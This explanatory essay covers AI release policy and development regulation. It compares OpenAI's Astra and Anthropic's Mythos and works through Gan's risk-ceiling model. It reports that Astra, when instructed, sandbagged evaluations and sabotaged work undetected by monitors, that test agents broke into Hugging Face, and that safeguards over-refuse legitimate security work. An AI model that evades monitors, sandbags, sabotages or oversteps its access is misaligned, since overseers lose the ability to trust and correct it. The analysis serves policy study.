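The documented security benefits come mostly from OpenAI's own tests. In one, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was reporting to the software's maintainers. Public users also get Astra's other abilities, which they would not under a release like Mythos Preview's.

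Blocking a function leaves the underlying ability in the model. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is good at security because it is good at understanding and modifying complex software, so removing one skill would probably damage the other. Developers therefore depend on training the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring would then have to stop the attack.

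OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks that seem unrelated to security. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wants.

OpenAI decided for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable. It also had a commercial reason to widen access, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue. This doesn't mean it chose badly, but it is a good reason to want someone else to check the decision.

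OpenAI had already tried a broader way of choosing users. In April it expanded a scheme that verifies people's identity and gives them access to more powerful functions at higher levels of verification. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that the scheme was meant for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It is fairer to small organisations than a list of invited partners, but an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do.

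The two companies' methods have since become more alike. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the unofficial site mythos.one, Anthropic now sells one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public and refuses high-risk requests or passes them to other Claude models, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted organisations and has looser safeguards.

A staged release can also enter a new stage without a new model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. An agent that runs all day has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that only responds to questions, so a careful developer would treat it as a new stage that needs its own evidence.

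### Dangers that limited release leaves in place

Limiting who can use a model mainly protects against misuse. OpenAI also lists the danger that a model takes harmful actions nobody authorised, and notes that this can happen during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, so restrictions on customers would not have stopped them.

For Astra, OpenAI therefore added stricter isolation, encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all of its internal activity and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has become harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. Without such instructions, it seems to behave better than its predecessor,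 receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

A model that misbehaves less can still be more dangerous if it is harder to catch. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 tasks and monitors miss 10% of these, which leaves two undetected. If a new model misbehaves in ten but monitors miss 30%, three go undetected. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this has happened with Astra, because they include only the misbehaviour that monitors flagged.

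In the £100 billion example, suppose that building the system and using it internally already carries a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, or an expected loss of £150 billion. Once the system exists and that danger has passed, giving the 200 laboratories access is still a good decision. But the system should not have been built, because the whole project has an expected loss of £175 billion and a benefit of only £40 billion.

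Limited access also works only until somebody else offers a similar model without restrictions, which could be an open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards. If defenders repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 41% of flaws are left after four months and 7% after a year. A restricted release is therefore much more useful if open-weight models are a year behind than if they are four months behind.

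Restricting access may lengthen the gap, because rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model they can use. But rivals can also steal an unreleased model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American companies' security is far too weak to keep out foreign governments.

### Rules for slower development

To reduce the danger from training and internal use, a government would have to regulate development itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes four kinds of rule:

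- **A pause:** companies use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve their models.
- **Minimum shares:** at least 70% of computing power goes to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **Older models for research:** companies may use AI to develop new AI only if the model they use is at least nine months old.
- **A risk limit:** each company may cause at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

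A pause is the easiest to enforce, but companies could use it to prepare data for later training. The minimum shares require a definition of safety research, which is hard to draw up because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The group would therefore make companies publish nearly all the code and results from that share. A company that used the share to improve its products would then be paying for work that its competitors could also use.

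The third rule delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. It also means the public would probably use a new model before the company could use it to build the next one.

The group prefers the risk limit in principle because it rewards anything that reduces danger, including a safer design that costs more to run. The other rules slow a company down even when it has found a safe way to go faster, and the minimum shares provide most of the extra time early on, when it is least useful. But a risk limit depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power is harder to abuse because anyone with access can check the numbers.

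### Gan's ceiling and deadline

A government that slows its own companies may want to promise that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay won't last long enough for a foreign rival to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when it can keep both promises. That depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

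In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. The hazard rate at any moment is

(danger of operating the current model + danger of advancing to the next) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every additional 0.69 of S halves the danger. Knowledge gained from today's model also protects against later ones.

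The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The combined hazard rate for three companies is capped at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month each. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so the developers have 30 months in total.

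Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month. A rate can exceed 1 because the danger builds up continuously, and this one means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The rate has to fall by a factor of

2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57

which takes about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. That fits into 30. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 / 30), no rule can keep both promises.

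Even 57% may not be enough, because the developer also has to build the new models, and each advance brings its own danger. Gan's solution is for the developer to put all its computing power into safety research for 12 months before building new models. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the developer has four times as much. It can then carry out its original development plan with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research. The developer can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work.

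At the 69% level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The improvement is larger than the difference between these figures, because the 75% is based on an assumption of more productive safety research. At half the assumed productivity, the risk at full speed would be about 94%.

Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of the value from the first two years, because they get no services until month 30. The five-year figure is low because services become much more valuable later, and the first two years make up only about 7% of the total.

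| Plan | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Risk at the assumed productivity | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide it between safety and customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
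| Learn for a year, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

Better evidence about safety research would therefore help customers too. If a government could be sure the research was as productive as assumed, it could choose the third plan and give up less than a third as much over five years.

If safety research were half as productive as assumed, a developer that slowed down just enough to obey the ceiling would be 25 months late instead of 12. With rules that fix shares of computing power, the timetable would hold but the risk would vary. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

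A monthly ceiling also allows more total risk than it seems to. A hazard rate held at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's plan is much safer because the hazard rate stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that wanted to limit the total risk would have to cap it directly.

The best time for the safety work is less certain. Bostrom expected researchers to learn most from a system that already exists, which favours a late pause. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge is lost by then, the best 12-month pause starts after nine months. It lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. However, a developer that waits may exceed the ceiling before its pause begins.

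### Where the scenario's numbers come from

The 75% risk, the 18 months, the year that a rival would need to catch up and the productivity of safety research are all judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. To derive the productivity figure, Gan took the group's guess that careful regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause, and calculated that each month of research must remove 8.3% of the later danger. If the group's guess is wrong, "69% of the assumed productivity" corresponds to a different amount of research progress.

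Gan found that the required productivity stays at 57% and 69% if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the plan with the lowest productivity requirement loses 43% of services over five years, because customers get nothing for four years.

The model also assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure the hazard rate, and that the danger ends once the final system is complete. It is therefore most useful for showing how the two promises conflict, and its 8% figure is a much weaker basis for deciding whether to go ahead.

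### Consent and withheld benefits

The strongest objection to partial measures is that they still impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. The 8% in Gan's scenario is 40 times the 0.2% limit in the £100 billion example, and above the 4.9% that is acceptable in Jones's model for faster growth alone when γ is 2. The AI Futures Project calls its own limit of 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation standard of one in a billion per flight hour. Per hour, the AI limit is about 14,000 times as high. If three companies each ran at the 1% limit for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 30%.

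Supporters can answer that 8% is far better than 75%. This is persuasive if a government can only slow its own companies while a rival abroad continues, but much less so if governments could agree to stop the most dangerous projects, because then full speed is not the only alternative. Limited release can make this harder to see, since a company that restricts who can use its current system looks cautious even while it builds a more powerful one.

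Others object that partial measures withhold help from people who need it now. Many of the first organisations to get Mythos Preview were among the richest companies in the world. A small hospital running its own old software could not use the model to look for flaws in it, and updates from Apple or Microsoft would not fix them. Bostrom's argument about deaths during a delay also applies, since a patient who dies in the second year of Gan's plan gains nothing from better services in the fifth.

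Gan's figures also overstate the losses from caution in one respect. They include all the services that customers would receive at full speed, without allowing for the scenario's 75% chance of a catastrophe that could interrupt them. The people who would have benefited in the first 18 months lose most from the delay.

Developers could reduce this loss by keeping older models and narrow medical tools available while they hold back the most dangerous system, though this would leave less computing power for safety research. They could also let an independent body choose who gets restricted access, with places for hospitals, water companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software. Each extra user would add some risk of a leak, but the people left out could ask someone other than the developer for access.
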